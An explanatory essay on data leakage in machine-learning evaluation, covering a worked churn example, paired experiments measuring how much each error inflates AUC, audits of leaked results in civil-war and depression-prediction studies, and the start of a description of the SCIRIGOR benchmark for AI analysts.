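In the fourth version, every input is legitimate. The analyst collects a year of history up to 31 May, with one row per customer per month. Each row holds that month's calls, data use and bill, plus the customer's postcode and sign-up month. She attaches the outcome, `left_in_june`, to each customer's twelve rows and splits the 120,000 rows at random.

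```python
train, test = train_test_split(rows, test_size=0.2)
```

Each row in the test data belongs to a customer with eleven other rows. The chance that all eleven are also in the test data is 0.2¹¹, or about 1 in 49 million, so in practice every customer in the test data also appears in the training data with the same outcome.

Consider a model that has learned nothing about why customers leave and simply looks people up. Suppose that postcode and sign-up month together identify 4,000 of the customers, 400 of them leavers and 3,600 stayers. The model gives each identified leaver a risk of 1, each identified stayer a risk of 0, and everyone else the average risk, 0.1. If we compare a random leaver with a random stayer, the model ranks them correctly unless it can identify neither. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and such ties count as half, so

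AUC = 1 − 0.36/2 = 0.82.

The highest-scoring tenth of the test rows also looks useful. It contains all the identified leavers, who make up 4% of all test rows. The rest of the tenth, 6% of all test rows, is unidentified customers, of whom one in ten leaves, so precision in the top tenth is (4 + 0.6)/10, or 46%. The analyst concludes that the model ranks customers well and that the company should write to the 1,000 with the highest scores each month. This conclusion follows from both numbers, and neither is high enough to look odd.

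For an out-of-time test, the analyst takes one row per customer at the start of each month, labels it with what happened in that month, and divides the rows by date:

```python
train = snapshots[snapshots.month == "2026-05"]  # who left in May?
test  = snapshots[snapshots.month == "2026-06"]  # who left in June?
```

Everyone who is still a customer on 1 June stayed through May. So the lookup gives a risk of 0 to all 4,000 customers it can identify, including the 400 who are about to leave, and the average risk to the rest. Those 4,000 include 40% of leavers and 40% of stayers, so the scores don't separate the two groups and AUC is 0.50. Precision among the top 1,000 falls from 46% to 10%.

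Many customers also appear on both sides of this split, which is fine because in July the company will be scoring customers it already knows and can use their history. The random split was wrong because a customer's rows on both sides shared a single outcome, so the training data contained outcomes from the test set.

Splitting by customer, with all of a person's rows on one side, would also expose the lookup, but it measures how well the model predicts churn for customers it has never seen. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), which predicts when programmers will delete lines of software, compared several splits using concordance, a measure similar to AUC but for the time until an event. Splitting by file put lines that programmers had added at the same time on both sides and gave a concordance of 0.83, while testing forward in time gave 0.72. Splitting by project gave the lowest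 scores, but it measured how well the model transfers to projects it has never seen. The study recommends testing forward in time from several cutoff dates and reporting the spread of the scores. A steep fall in accuracy as the split gets coarser is a sign of this kind of leak.

Keeping customers separate also doesn't show whether a model will stay accurate when conditions change. *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (2018) found churn predictions more accurate when the test data came from the same period as the training data than when they came from two months later. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) says that, for predicting how long computing jobs will run, high scores from random splits are not evidence that a model is ready to use. Gregory trained his KKBOX model on January, tuned it on February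 and tested it on March.

### What a manager who trusted each conclusion would lose

Suppose July repeats June, with 10,000 customers on the 1st and 1,000 departures during the month. The manager acts on each conclusion in turn. Each offer costs $50 and brings in $240 on average when it goes to a leaver.

| Error | Offers planned | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention-call flag | 990 flagged customers | +$166,500 | $0 |
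| Fan-out join | All 10,000 customers | +$100,000 | −$260,000 |
| Login gap measured on 30 June | 2,300 silent customers | +$113,000 | −$10,500 |
| Random split of monthly rows | 1,000 highest scores | +$60,400 | −$26,000 |

With the retention-call flag, the manager opens the list on 1 July and finds it empty. The company spends nothing on offers but also saves no customers, and it may have turned down a weaker model that would have worked. With the login rule, the list has 1,650 names instead of the expected 2,300, which might make an attentive manager suspicious. The other two campaigns go out as planned.

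The loss depends more on how many offers the company sends and whether the true precision is above or below break-even than on how impressive the false score looked. The flag had the highest precision and cost the company nothing directly, whereas the largest loss came from a simple average that involved no model.

That makes the results sensitive to the assumption that one leaver in five accepts. If three in ten accepted, the login campaign would make $25,500, but the manager would have expected $227,000. If every offer worked, as in Roy's costs, break-even would be about 4%, and writing to all 10,000 customers would be right even though the churn rate behind the decision was wrong.

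The figures also assume, optimistically, that an offer sent on 1 July arrives in time for everyone who leaves that month. *Prediction Modeling and Analysis for Telecom Customer Churn in Two Months* (2019), which uses data on about 2.7 million China Unicom customers, takes inputs from one month, reserves the next for the retention campaign, and predicts who will leave in the month after that. The telephone company would need the same gap if its offers took weeks to work, and the analyst would then have to measure every input a month earlier.

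## Controlled experiments on how much each error inflates a result

The telephone company example used invented numbers. To measure how much an error inflates a score on real data, researchers run the same analysis twice, once correctly and once with a single error that they plant on purpose. The data, the model, the evaluation split and the random seed stay the same. The inflation is then

ΔAUC = AUC with the error − AUC without it.

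Changing only one thing at a time matters more than it may seem. Selçuk Korkmaz, who wrote the *bioLeak* package, compared a careful and a deliberately leaky model of three-year survival in ovarian cancer. The careful model had an AUC of 0.610 and the leaky one 0.810, so leakage seems to have added 0.200. But the leaky version also skipped a step that kept only 100 genes, and it split patients at random instead of holding out whole studies. When Korkmaz made the changes one by one, skipping the gene filter added 0.072, although that isn't an error at all. The random split added 0.035, and the leaking inputs added 0.093, less than half of the total. (Another order of changes would give somewhat different shares.)

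*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports the largest set of paired experiments, covering 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median dataset has 1,901 rows, and the median number of input columns is 18. Both versions of each analysis use five-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the rows into five parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other four. Roth also reran the correct analysis with different random seeds. This typically changed the scores of random forests, which average many decision trees, by about 0.003, so a smaller difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

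Ankit Sharma's benchmark in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* is much smaller, with six public datasets and two synthetic ones. It tests five errors on each dataset, using three kinds of model and five random splits, for a total of 600 paired comparisons. The table shows the main results of both studies on one scale.

| Planted error | Roth: mean ΔAUC | Sharma: mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns before the split | 0.000 | 0.000 |
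| Filling in missing values before the split | – | −0.001 |
| Choosing the best of ten models on the test data | +0.040 | – |
| Target encoding before the split | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Selecting among many columns before the split | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Copying test rows into the training data | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |

These figures depend on how severe an error the experimenter plants. Sharma copies a fifth of the test rows into the training data, while Roth's range is for 10% duplication in models that memorise easily. A real fan-out join might repeat every leaver, or only three rows in a million. The table therefore compares errors of a chosen size, and an average over real mistakes could be quite different. Roth lists as a limitation that the study did not test whether planted leaks resemble natural ones.

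### Preprocessing before the split, and choosing models on the test data

Textbooks often illustrate leakage with scaling. An analyst subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, but calculates both from all the rows, including the test rows. In Roth's experiments, this changed AUC by 0.000 on average. Removing outliers, grouping values into bins and compressing the columns into fewer ones each changed it by less than 0.005. The only larger change came from a chain of three such steps before the split, which lowered AUC by 0.007 and made the faulty analysis look slightly worse than the correct one.

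Scaling before the split has a small effect because a column's mean over 1,901 rows is almost the same as its mean over four fifths of them, and neither mean is calculated from the outcomes. Even with 50 rows, scaling early added only 0.005.

Preprocessing steps that ignore the outcome can still strongly bias a cross-validated score on some datasets, upwards or downwards. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) reports this for three such steps: selecting columns by their variance, grouping rare categories and rescaling. Moscovich calls for more research, particularly on data with few rows and many columns, whereas Roth's datasets typically have far more rows than columns.

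Choosing among models on the test data inflates the score more. Roth scored ten models on the test data and reported the best score. Compared with picking one model at random, this added 0.040 on average and raised the score in 92% of datasets. An increase of that size would lift a churn model from 0.77 to 0.81, above the telephone company's threshold of 0.80.

However, part of the 0.040 is real, because the best of ten models is often a better model and would also do better on new customers. To estimate how much of the gain is luck, Roth ran the same model with ten random seeds and kept the best score, assuming that any gain from this is luck. By this estimate, luck accounts for about 90% of the effect at the median dataset size, but only about 8% at 100,000 rows. A company with 100,000 customers would gain about 0.035 by picking the best of ten models, and only about 0.003 of that would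 disappear when the model was used on new customers.

The 90% figure is shaky, though. In one experiment, keeping the best of ten seeds added 0.045. In another, it added nothing for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, and 0.016 for random forests, where the gain from K seeds followed

ΔAUC = 0.0055 + 0.0046 × ln K.

If 0.016 is closer to the truth, luck would explain less than half of the 0.040. With only one model to choose from, peeking can't help, so the two versions should score the same on average, but the peeking version scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should mostly cancel over 2,047 datasets. The two versions probably differed in some other way too, so 0.040 is best treated as a rough estimate.

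### Duplicates, target encoding and feature selection

If a test row also appears in the training data, a model can recall the answer instead of predicting it. How much this inflates its score depends on how well the model memorises. An unrestricted decision tree can keep dividing the training data until almost every row has its own branch, while logistic regression has only one weight per column to adjust. At 10% duplication, Roth found the smallest effect in naive Bayes, another simple model, followed by logistic regression, and the largest in single decision trees. The gap in inflation between logistic regression and decision trees grew from 0.011 at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%. In Sharma's benchmark, duplicates raised AUC by 0.0255 for random forests and 0.0065 for logistic regression.

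The inflation is largest in small datasets. Oversampling a rare outcome before splitting the data added 0.247 to the result at 50 rows but only 0.069 at 2,000, because copied rows matter less when the model has many others to learn from.

**Target encoding** replaces a category with the average outcome of its members. A churn analyst might replace each postcode with the share of its customers who left. If she calculates that share before splitting off the test set, it includes the test customers' own outcomes. In a postcode with five customers, each outcome has a fifth of the weight in that average.

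Sharma tested this by adding a random category unrelated to the outcome, so any systematic gain had to be false. The gain averaged 2.42 points across all models. For logistic regression, it was 5.87 points when each category had about two rows, 2.87 at five rows and 0.61 at fifty. Full postcodes, with few customers each, are therefore riskier than regions. Roth used real categories from 1,208 datasets and found a similar average gain of 0.021, or 2.1 points.

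**Feature selection** before the split lets the analyst keep columns that match the test outcomes by chance. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and selected the best 25 or fewer, which inflated AUC by 1.93 points. Roth added no noise and found a gain of only 0.001 on ordinary datasets, and 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows. Most churn datasets have far fewer columns per row. Even the AI agent that built over 200 new columns for 10,000 bank customers had about 50 rows per new column.

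However, Sharma's averages may understate the inflation in churn models. Four of the six public datasets have a correct AUC above 0.98, which leaves almost no room for inflation. Target encoding did not inflate the AUC on a wine dataset, where the correct AUC was 0.997, but added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where it was 0.703. Churn models tend to have AUCs closer to 0.703 than to 0.997.

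When Roth planted four errors at once, the total inflation was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of datasets.

### What "peek normalization" does in bioLeak

Korkmaz's simulations in *bioLeak* seem to contradict the finding that scaling is harmless. Korkmaz compared a correct analysis with four kinds of leakage across 9,000 simulated datasets. One kind, "peek normalization", raised AUC by an average of 0.244 when the inputs had real predictive value.

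Normalization is another word for scaling, but this procedure doesn't scale anything. It adds an input column equal to the outcome plus a little random noise:

x = y + ε,

where y is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, and ε has a standard deviation of 0.3. This is target leakage in nearly its purest form.

The resulting AUC is easy to work out. Take a random case and a random non-case. The difference between their x values averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. The case ranks higher unless noise turns the difference negative, so

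AUC = Φ(1/0.42) ≈ 0.99,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Korkmaz measured 0.99 when no other input had any predictive value. With useful inputs, the correct analysis averaged 0.75, and 0.244 is nearly the whole distance from there to a perfect score. If the correct AUC had been 0.60, the same column would have added about 0.39.

So Korkmaz's simulations don't contradict Roth's scaling experiments, which leaked the test rows' means but not their outcomes. Korkmaz states that the simulations don't isolate preprocessing leakage, and warns against using them to rank errors by severity.

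Two other names in *bioLeak* need the same care, because both errors also add an input computed from the outcome. "Subject overlap" (+0.089) adds each patient's average outcome, and "batch confounding" (+0.093) adds the average outcome of each laboratory batch. Only "look-ahead" (+0.028) works differently, by moving a future measurement into the current row. Its effect is small partly because measurements in the simulation were only weakly related over time.

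### Target leakage in real columns

A column made by adding noise to the outcome only crudely imitates a leak like the retention-call flag, and the larger experiments leave out leaks like this. Roth excludes leaks that take knowledge of the field to recognise, and Sharma excludes proxies for the outcome and measurements taken after it. Studying these leaks requires knowing when each value entered the database, which public datasets seldom record.

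Hospital data can contain a kind of leakage that the experiments miss. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examines models that predict in-hospital death partly from billing codes for diagnoses. Staff can revise these codes throughout the stay and finalise them only after discharge. A patient might arrive with unexplained abdominal pain, then develop septic shock and cardiac arrest before dying. A model given all the final codes would "predict" that death using the code for the cardiac arrest.

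The amount by which target leakage inflates a result varies widely. In Bao and colleagues' hospital records, leaking inputs added 0.07 to AUC. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports a much larger gap for ovarian cancer risk, with an AUC above 0.999 for several models given every numeric column and about 0.70 after an audit for leakage. That comparison isn't strictly paired, because the audited analysis also restricted the models to panels of biomarkers and may have discarded legitimate information. A leaking column can raise the AUC by any amount up to the difference between the correct AUC and 1, depending on how closely it follows the outcome.

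### Oversampling on the IBM Telco benchmark

Roy's audit brings the paired design to churn. The data, which IBM released as a sample, describe 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, of whom 26.5% left. Many studies balance the two groups with SMOTE, a method that invents new leavers. It takes two similar leavers, a and b, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

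new row = a + λ(b − a), with λ between 0 and 1.

In the faulty order, an analyst runs SMOTE on all the data and then splits it. Roy compared this with the correct order for ten kinds of model and 15 random seeds. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Roy also repeated the comparison with class weighting, which makes mistakes on leavers count more during fitting without creating rows.

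| Treatment of the imbalance | F1, correct order | F1, faulty order |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.579 | 0.839 |
| Class weighting | 0.570 | 0.572 |
| Average of the two | 0.574 | 0.706 |

The audit's headline figure, an inflation of 13.1 percentage points in the bottom row, is the average of 26 points from SMOTE alone and almost none with class weighting. With class weighting, scaling is the only step done before the split, and its tiny effect agrees with Roth's result for scaling.

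Roy attributes the inflation to synthetic rows with parents in the test data. About 36.6% of the synthetic rows in the training data had at least one such parent, so the model learned from points between test customers and their neighbours. This share comes from the split rather than the dataset. If each parent has a 20% chance of landing in the test data, the chance that at least one of the two does is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

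Running SMOTE before the split also makes the test easier, which accounts for a good part of the 26 points. Leavers then make up half of the test data instead of 26.5%, and F1 rises with the share of leavers even if the model is no better. Roy's averages imply that the correct SMOTE models find about 60% of leavers and wrongly flag about 17% of stayers. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same rates would give an F1 of about 0.68 instead of 0.58. For logistic regression, this calculation gives 0.77, and the measured score in the faulty order was 0.78, so the easier test explains almost all of its apparent 15-point gain. More flexible models gained up to 30 points, and most of that needs another explanation, such as memorisation.

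AUC is a fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on the share of leavers. Averaged over SMOTE and class weighting, AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.859. If class weighting added nothing to AUC, as it added nothing to F1, then SMOTE added about 0.11, well above the averages for duplicates in the earlier table.

The pattern held on two other datasets. Applying SMOTE in the faulty order inflated F1 by 12.7 points for an Iranian telephone company and 30.5 points for a bank, while class weighting added at most 0.05 points. But the error probably doesn't explain the most impressive published result on the IBM data, an accuracy of 99.01%, because the faulty SMOTE models in the audit reached only 84%. Roy didn't reproduce that study, however.

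### TotalCharges and a misleading account of churn

Roy also found a problem that doesn't change the score but misleads anyone who asks why customers leave. The IBM data have a `TotalCharges` column, which records the total amount billed to each customer. This total nearly equals the number of months a customer has stayed multiplied by the monthly charge, and the data already include both as columns. Their product explains 99.9% of the variation in `TotalCharges`.

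Removing the column lowers accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, which is within the variation between random seeds. Yet the column ranks ninth of 30 inputs under SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs by how much each one pushed it up or down. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, SHAP can split the credit between them, even if the model would be about as accurate with only one.

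An analyst reading the ranking might report that the total a customer has paid is one of the ten main drivers of churn, separate from length of stay and monthly price, and then suggest rewards tied to lifetime spending. Her claim about churn would match the SHAP values, which correctly describe how this model uses its inputs. But the total adds almost no information to the other two columns, and the ranking is no evidence that changing a customer's total would change the chance of leaving.

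Roy doesn't call this leakage, since the column is available at the prediction date and the accuracy is real. The proposed check predicts each numeric column from the others and flags any column for which they explain more than 95% of the variation. The analyst then refits the model without the flagged column to see whether it performs worse. Three columns in the Iranian telephone data exceeded the threshold, and none in the bank data did.

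### Tests on later data

Comparing a correct analysis with a faulty one can't reveal an error that random cross-validation introduces into both. If the data change over time, shuffling the months lets both analyses train on the future, and subtracting one result from the other cancels that advantage. Roth therefore ran a separate experiment that compared tests on shuffled data with tests on later rows. Testing forward in time leaves less training data for the early tests, so Roth used training sets of the same sizes for the shuffled version.

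On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, shuffling added 0.023 on average. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no effect, the difference was −0.006. However, the 0.023 average is based on little data. Shuffling inflated results on 8 of the 14 datasets, and the largest effect, in card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full dataset. If the average included the 0.12, replacing it with 0.013 would lower the average to about 0.015.

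Pavel Gurov's *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* examines how the choice of data split inflates a score, using 32.5 million lines from 120 software projects. Concordance was 0.83 when the data were split by file, but 0.72 in a forward test. The model predicts when programmers will remove a line using only facts known when it was written, so future information in the inputs cannot explain the drop. Most of the drop comes from lines added in the same commit (a single batch of changes), which share context and are often removed or kept together. Keeping each commit entirely in either the training or the test data lowered concordance to about 0.75. The remaining drop to 0.72 may partly reflect real changes over time. The size of the leak also depended on the outcome being predicted, and concordance fell by only about 0.06 for small local edits.

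A single out-of-time test can mislead. Gurov repeated the forward test from five cutoff dates, and concordance for removals ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, so the 0.72 figure is the highest of the five. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which compares splits for predicting how far posts and papers spread, found that the effect of a random split depended on the dataset. On one dataset, it improved every method's results, often by a large margin.

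In *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*, Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026) tested churn models on bookings from a car-wash service. Each input row summarises a customer's last 30 days, and the customer counts as churned if they make no booking in the next 30. They built the models on data from late 2024 and applied them unchanged to June and July 2025.

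| Model | AUC, 2024 test | AUC, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a series of decision trees) | 0.941 | 0.911 |
| LSTM (a neural network that reads the windows in order) | 0.940 | 0.830 |

The researchers planted no error here, so these drops don't measure inflation as the paired experiments do. Customers may have changed, or the 2024 test may have been too easy. One input is the month of the last booking, and a model trained only on the last months of the year has no basis for interpreting June.

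The two rows also aren't directly comparable. The accuracy, precision and recall that Mufti and colleagues report imply that churners made up about 43% of the 2025 cases for XGBoost but 73% for the LSTM, so the two models had different test cases. Their conclusion that XGBoost is more stable agrees with the AUCs, but both models need to be tested on the same cases to check it. If a company required only an AUC of 0.80, both models would still pass on the later data.

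### A missing join in a real study

None of these experiments deliberately introduces a bad join. Roth, Sharma and Roy all start from finished tables, in which any joining is already done. Gurov, however, made a bad join by accident and published the results before and after correcting it.

The study required knowing how long each line of code remained at risk of deletion. When a programmer rewrites a line, the original can no longer be deleted, so its record should end at the rewrite. Gurov's code lacked the join to the table of rewrites, so 19.8% of the lines in the sample stayed in the analysis as survivors for an average of 1,081 days too long.

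The error reversed a trend. The study uses a hazard ratio to measure how a line's length affects how quickly it disappears. A ratio below 1 means longer lines disappear more slowly.

| Age of the line | Without the join | With the join |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 days | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| After one year | 0.691 | 0.896 |

In the faulty numbers, length protects a line more as the line gets older. In the corrected numbers, the protection fades and is no longer statistically significant after a year. Longer lines are rewritten more often, so the missing join overstated their survival the most. Gurov found the mistake only by comparing the database query with the definition in the paper.

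## Surveys of leakage in published research

Gurov caught the missing join and published the numbers with and without it. In many other studies, the researchers, peer reviewers and editors all missed the leakage, and someone else found it after publication.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Their 2022 preprint of the paper reported 329, from only 20 reviews. Stricter counting probably explains much of the drop. For example, the preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, whereas their later list counts 16.

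That running list, on a website also called *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covers 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan last updated it in May 2024. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the papers, almost a quarter.

### How Kapoor and Narayanan compiled the list

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which other researchers had checked the work of a field, and added up the results. The only papers they audited themselves were a dozen on civil war. They present their total as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which makes a systematic search difficult. Most of the reviews also relied on the text of the papers and would have missed errors that appear only in the code.

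The list can't show how common leakage is, because it includes only reviews that found some. Researchers are also more likely to audit a field they already distrust, and more likely to publish the audit if it finds problems. Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Together, these 20 found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%), but the share ranged from 15% in one review to 100% in two.

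*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate. As a count of affected papers it surely is, since nobody has audited most of the literature. Medical fields make up most of the list, and the article suggests that this may be because medicine checks its published work more thoroughly. If so, the mix of fields on the list partly reflects where people have looked.

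### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. The table matches each type to the errors in the churn example and gives the number of reviews on the running list that report it. (One review's entry ends with "others", so some counts may be slightly low.)

| Type of leakage | Closest error in the churn example | Reviews, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | Wrong evaluation split | 14 |
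| Preprocessing training and test data together | Wrong evaluation split | 10 |
| Selecting inputs using the test data | Wrong evaluation split | 9 |
| Duplicates across the split | Wrong evaluation split, or a fan-out join before it | 4 |
| Inputs the model should not have | Target leakage, or temporal contamination if the input is too recent | 7 |
| Test data older than some training data | Temporal contamination | 4 |
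| Related cases on both sides of the split | Wrong evaluation split | 11 |
| Test data that don't represent the population in the claim | None | 6 |

The last type broadens the usual meaning of leakage. One study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than the real task. Kapoor and Narayanan include this type because it inflates scores, as other leaks do. A narrower definition would remove only one entry from the list, with three papers.

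These surveys have no separate category for bad joins and provide no evidence about how often a join corrupts a total without causing leakage.

Readers can often spot the most common error on the list, a missing test set, in a paper's methods section. Most of the reviews were based on the papers' text, so many of the listed errors must have been visible there. The list therefore includes both errors that peer reviewers couldn't see and errors that they could have seen but missed or accepted.

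### Predicting civil wars

A count of flawed papers doesn't show whether their conclusions were wrong, so Kapoor and Narayanan redid the analyses in one field, civil war prediction. Of the 124 papers their search returned, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage. Those four were also the only ones that claimed complex models predict much better than logistic regression, and all had appeared in leading political science journals.

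The earliest of these papers is *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, by Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, published in *Political Analysis* in 2016. The main dataset has 7,140 rows, one per country per year, and a civil war begins in 116 of them. In cross-validation, a random forest had an AUC of 0.91, while three logistic regressions from earlier research had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.82. Muchlinski and colleagues also tested the models on data they collected for later years, where the random forest had an AUC of 0.94 and the best logistic regression had 0.90. They concluded that random forests predict the onset of civil war more accurately, which follows from both sets of scores.

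The leak came from the way Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values. In the later data, more than 95% of the values were missing, which the paper didn't mention, and 70 of the 90 input columns were empty. The researchers filled the gaps with software that estimates a missing value from the other columns, but they ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcome (war or peace) among those columns. The filled-in values therefore depended on the outcome that the model was later supposed to predict from them.

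In the column for agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy, for example, countries at peace and countries entering a war had overlapping values in the original training data. Among the values that the software filled in, the two groups separated completely, and the peaceful cases clustered in a narrow band. A random forest can learn such a band, but logistic regression can't, because with one weight per column its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the column's value increases. The leak therefore helped the complex model more and gave it a false advantage.

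Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with a simulation. They generated 2,000 cases with one moderately useful input, deleted a share of its values, filled them in by the same method and tested a random forest. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting data should make prediction harder.

Two later papers reused the training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values. *Do the robot* (Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017) is about how researchers can improve their forecasts step by step. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Wang, 2018), a comment on the 2016 paper, tests two other methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives the AUC of the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper, before and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leak.

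| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (later data) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

In every row, the reported scores support the claim that the complex model predicts better, so a conclusion-consistency check should pass all three. After correction, the complex model scores 0.01 higher in Wang's case and lower in the other two. When Kapoor and Narayanan also tested Wang's models on later years only, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression 0.80.

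The first row is the weakest evidence. Its test data contain only 19 wars, so the reported and corrected gaps are both imprecise, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend testing a model on data with 95% of the values missing. The other two corrections are better tests because only about 17% of the values in their dataset were missing.

The fourth paper had a different leak. It predicted whether a civil war was under way in a given country and year, and reported 99.0% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for always predicting peace. But its inputs included other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress in that country and year, which is target leakage. Without such columns, the best tree-based model reached 97.4%, compared with 97.5% for repeating the previous year's outcome.

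The four papers are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them inherited the same mistake, so there are only two independent leaks, both in a small field.

### What the critics found and missed

The 2016 paper received far more scrutiny than most. Gill (2018), then the journal's editor, describes in *Adventures in Replication* how the staff reran the analysis in-house and found no errors. Outside researchers then wrote two independent, peer-reviewed critiques.

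Wang noticed that a graph in Muchlinski and colleagues' paper didn't match the text. The text gave the random forest's AUC as 0.91, but the area under the plotted curve was 0.97 because they had drawn it from a model tested on its own training data. A check that compares reported numbers could catch this mismatch. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, agreed and corrected the graph. But the correction did not fix the leak, and Wang went on to report an AUC of 0.94 from the same filled-in data.

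Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, went further by comparing the paper with its code. To test the model on later data, the code drew 737 predictions at random from those for the old data and compared them with the new outcomes, instead of making predictions for the new cases. Muchlinski and colleagues replied that they had posted the wrong file, and they rebuilt the analysis. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg also ran their own test on later years and found no substantial advantage for random forests, disputing the conclusion before Kapoor and Narayanan did. But Kapoor and Narayanan report that neither critique identified the error in filling in missing values, which was still in the revised code.

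In their reply, Muchlinski and colleagues stood by their findings and cited Colaresi and Mahmood as further support, but this wasn't independent because both papers used the same filled-in data. They also rightly warned that "a substantively erroneous or even fraudulent paper can replicate perfectly."

AI Snake Oil argues that predicting civil wars with an AUC well above 0.90 should have sounded impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, unless suspecting an error is different from finding one. Yet Wang called the improvement "dramatic" and tried to extend it. An implausible score is a useful warning only to readers who already know roughly how well anyone can predict the outcome.

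Peer review is only loosely comparable to an automated conclusion-consistency check. Reviewers have more information than the results and conclusion, because they know the field and read the methods section. They also judge novelty and importance, have limited time and often can't see the code or data. Nobody can calculate how often papers with leakage pass review without knowing how many were rejected, and the published record contains only accepted papers.

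Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to submit a "model info sheet", a form with 21 questions about the data split, the inputs and the population the claim covers. They judge that it would have exposed the leak in each of the four papers, although they already knew what the leaks were. Without code to check the answers against, a reviewer could still believe a false one.

### Leaked results in a meta-analysis

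A leaked score can also spread into meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Long, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Brain magnetic resonance imaging outperforms clinical severity ratings*, compared two ways of predicting whether a treatment for depression will work: brain scans (MRI), and clinical information such as symptom scores. Their full meta-analysis measures accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio,

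DOR = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN),

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A useless test has a DOR of 1, so its logarithm is 0.

van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, went back to the pooled studies. They found signs of leakage in at least 20 of the MRI studies (45%) and 5 of the clinical ones (38%). The researchers had picked out variables that differed between patients who improved and patients who didn't, using the whole dataset, and had then trained and tested a model on those variables. This is the early feature selection in Roth's and Sharma's experiments, and brain scans offer far more columns to choose from than most churn data.

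van de Mortel and van Wingen then pooled only the studies that seemed to have tested their models on independent data.

| | log DOR, all studies | log DOR, without apparent leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 2.53 | 2.02 |
| Clinical information | 1.62 | 1.32 |

If a test is equally accurate for both groups of patients, the figures for brain scans correspond to a drop in accuracy from about 78% to 73%, and the figures for clinical information correspond to a drop from 69% to 66%.

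The meta-analysis's main conclusion held, unlike those of the civil war papers. Brain scans still did better, though with a p-value of 0.04 and more disagreement among the studies. van de Mortel and van Wingen call the remaining advantage "much smaller", but the gap in log DOR fell only from 0.91 to 0.70, or by about a quarter. The loss of certainty matters more. The removed studies may also have differed in other ways, such as size or type of treatment, so removing them isn't the same as correcting them. Some leakage may remain too, since the classification relied on each paper's description of its methods.

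Anyone who pooled the studies could have read those descriptions. But the calculation needs only a table of right and wrong predictions from each study, which doesn't show how the researchers chose their variables.

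## How often AI analysts draw coherent conclusions from wrong results

Researchers can measure how often wrong results pass a check more easily with AI agents than with published papers, because they can give an agent a hundred analyses, keep every attempt and recompute every result. Liu and colleagues did this with their SCIRIGOR benchmark. They separately scored whether each result was right and whether the agent's claims agreed with it.

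### How SCIRIGOR grades an analysis

In each of the 100 cases, an AI agent must compute the numbers behind one figure, or a few panels of one, in a published study. The 27 source articles cover subjects from research funding to the brightness of asteroids. The agent receives a question, some context and data ready to analyse, but never sees the article or the authors' code. It must return a program, a file of numerical results, a figure and a list of short claims. Before admitting a case, Liu and colleagues ran the authors' code twice and confirmed that it reproduced the published figure.

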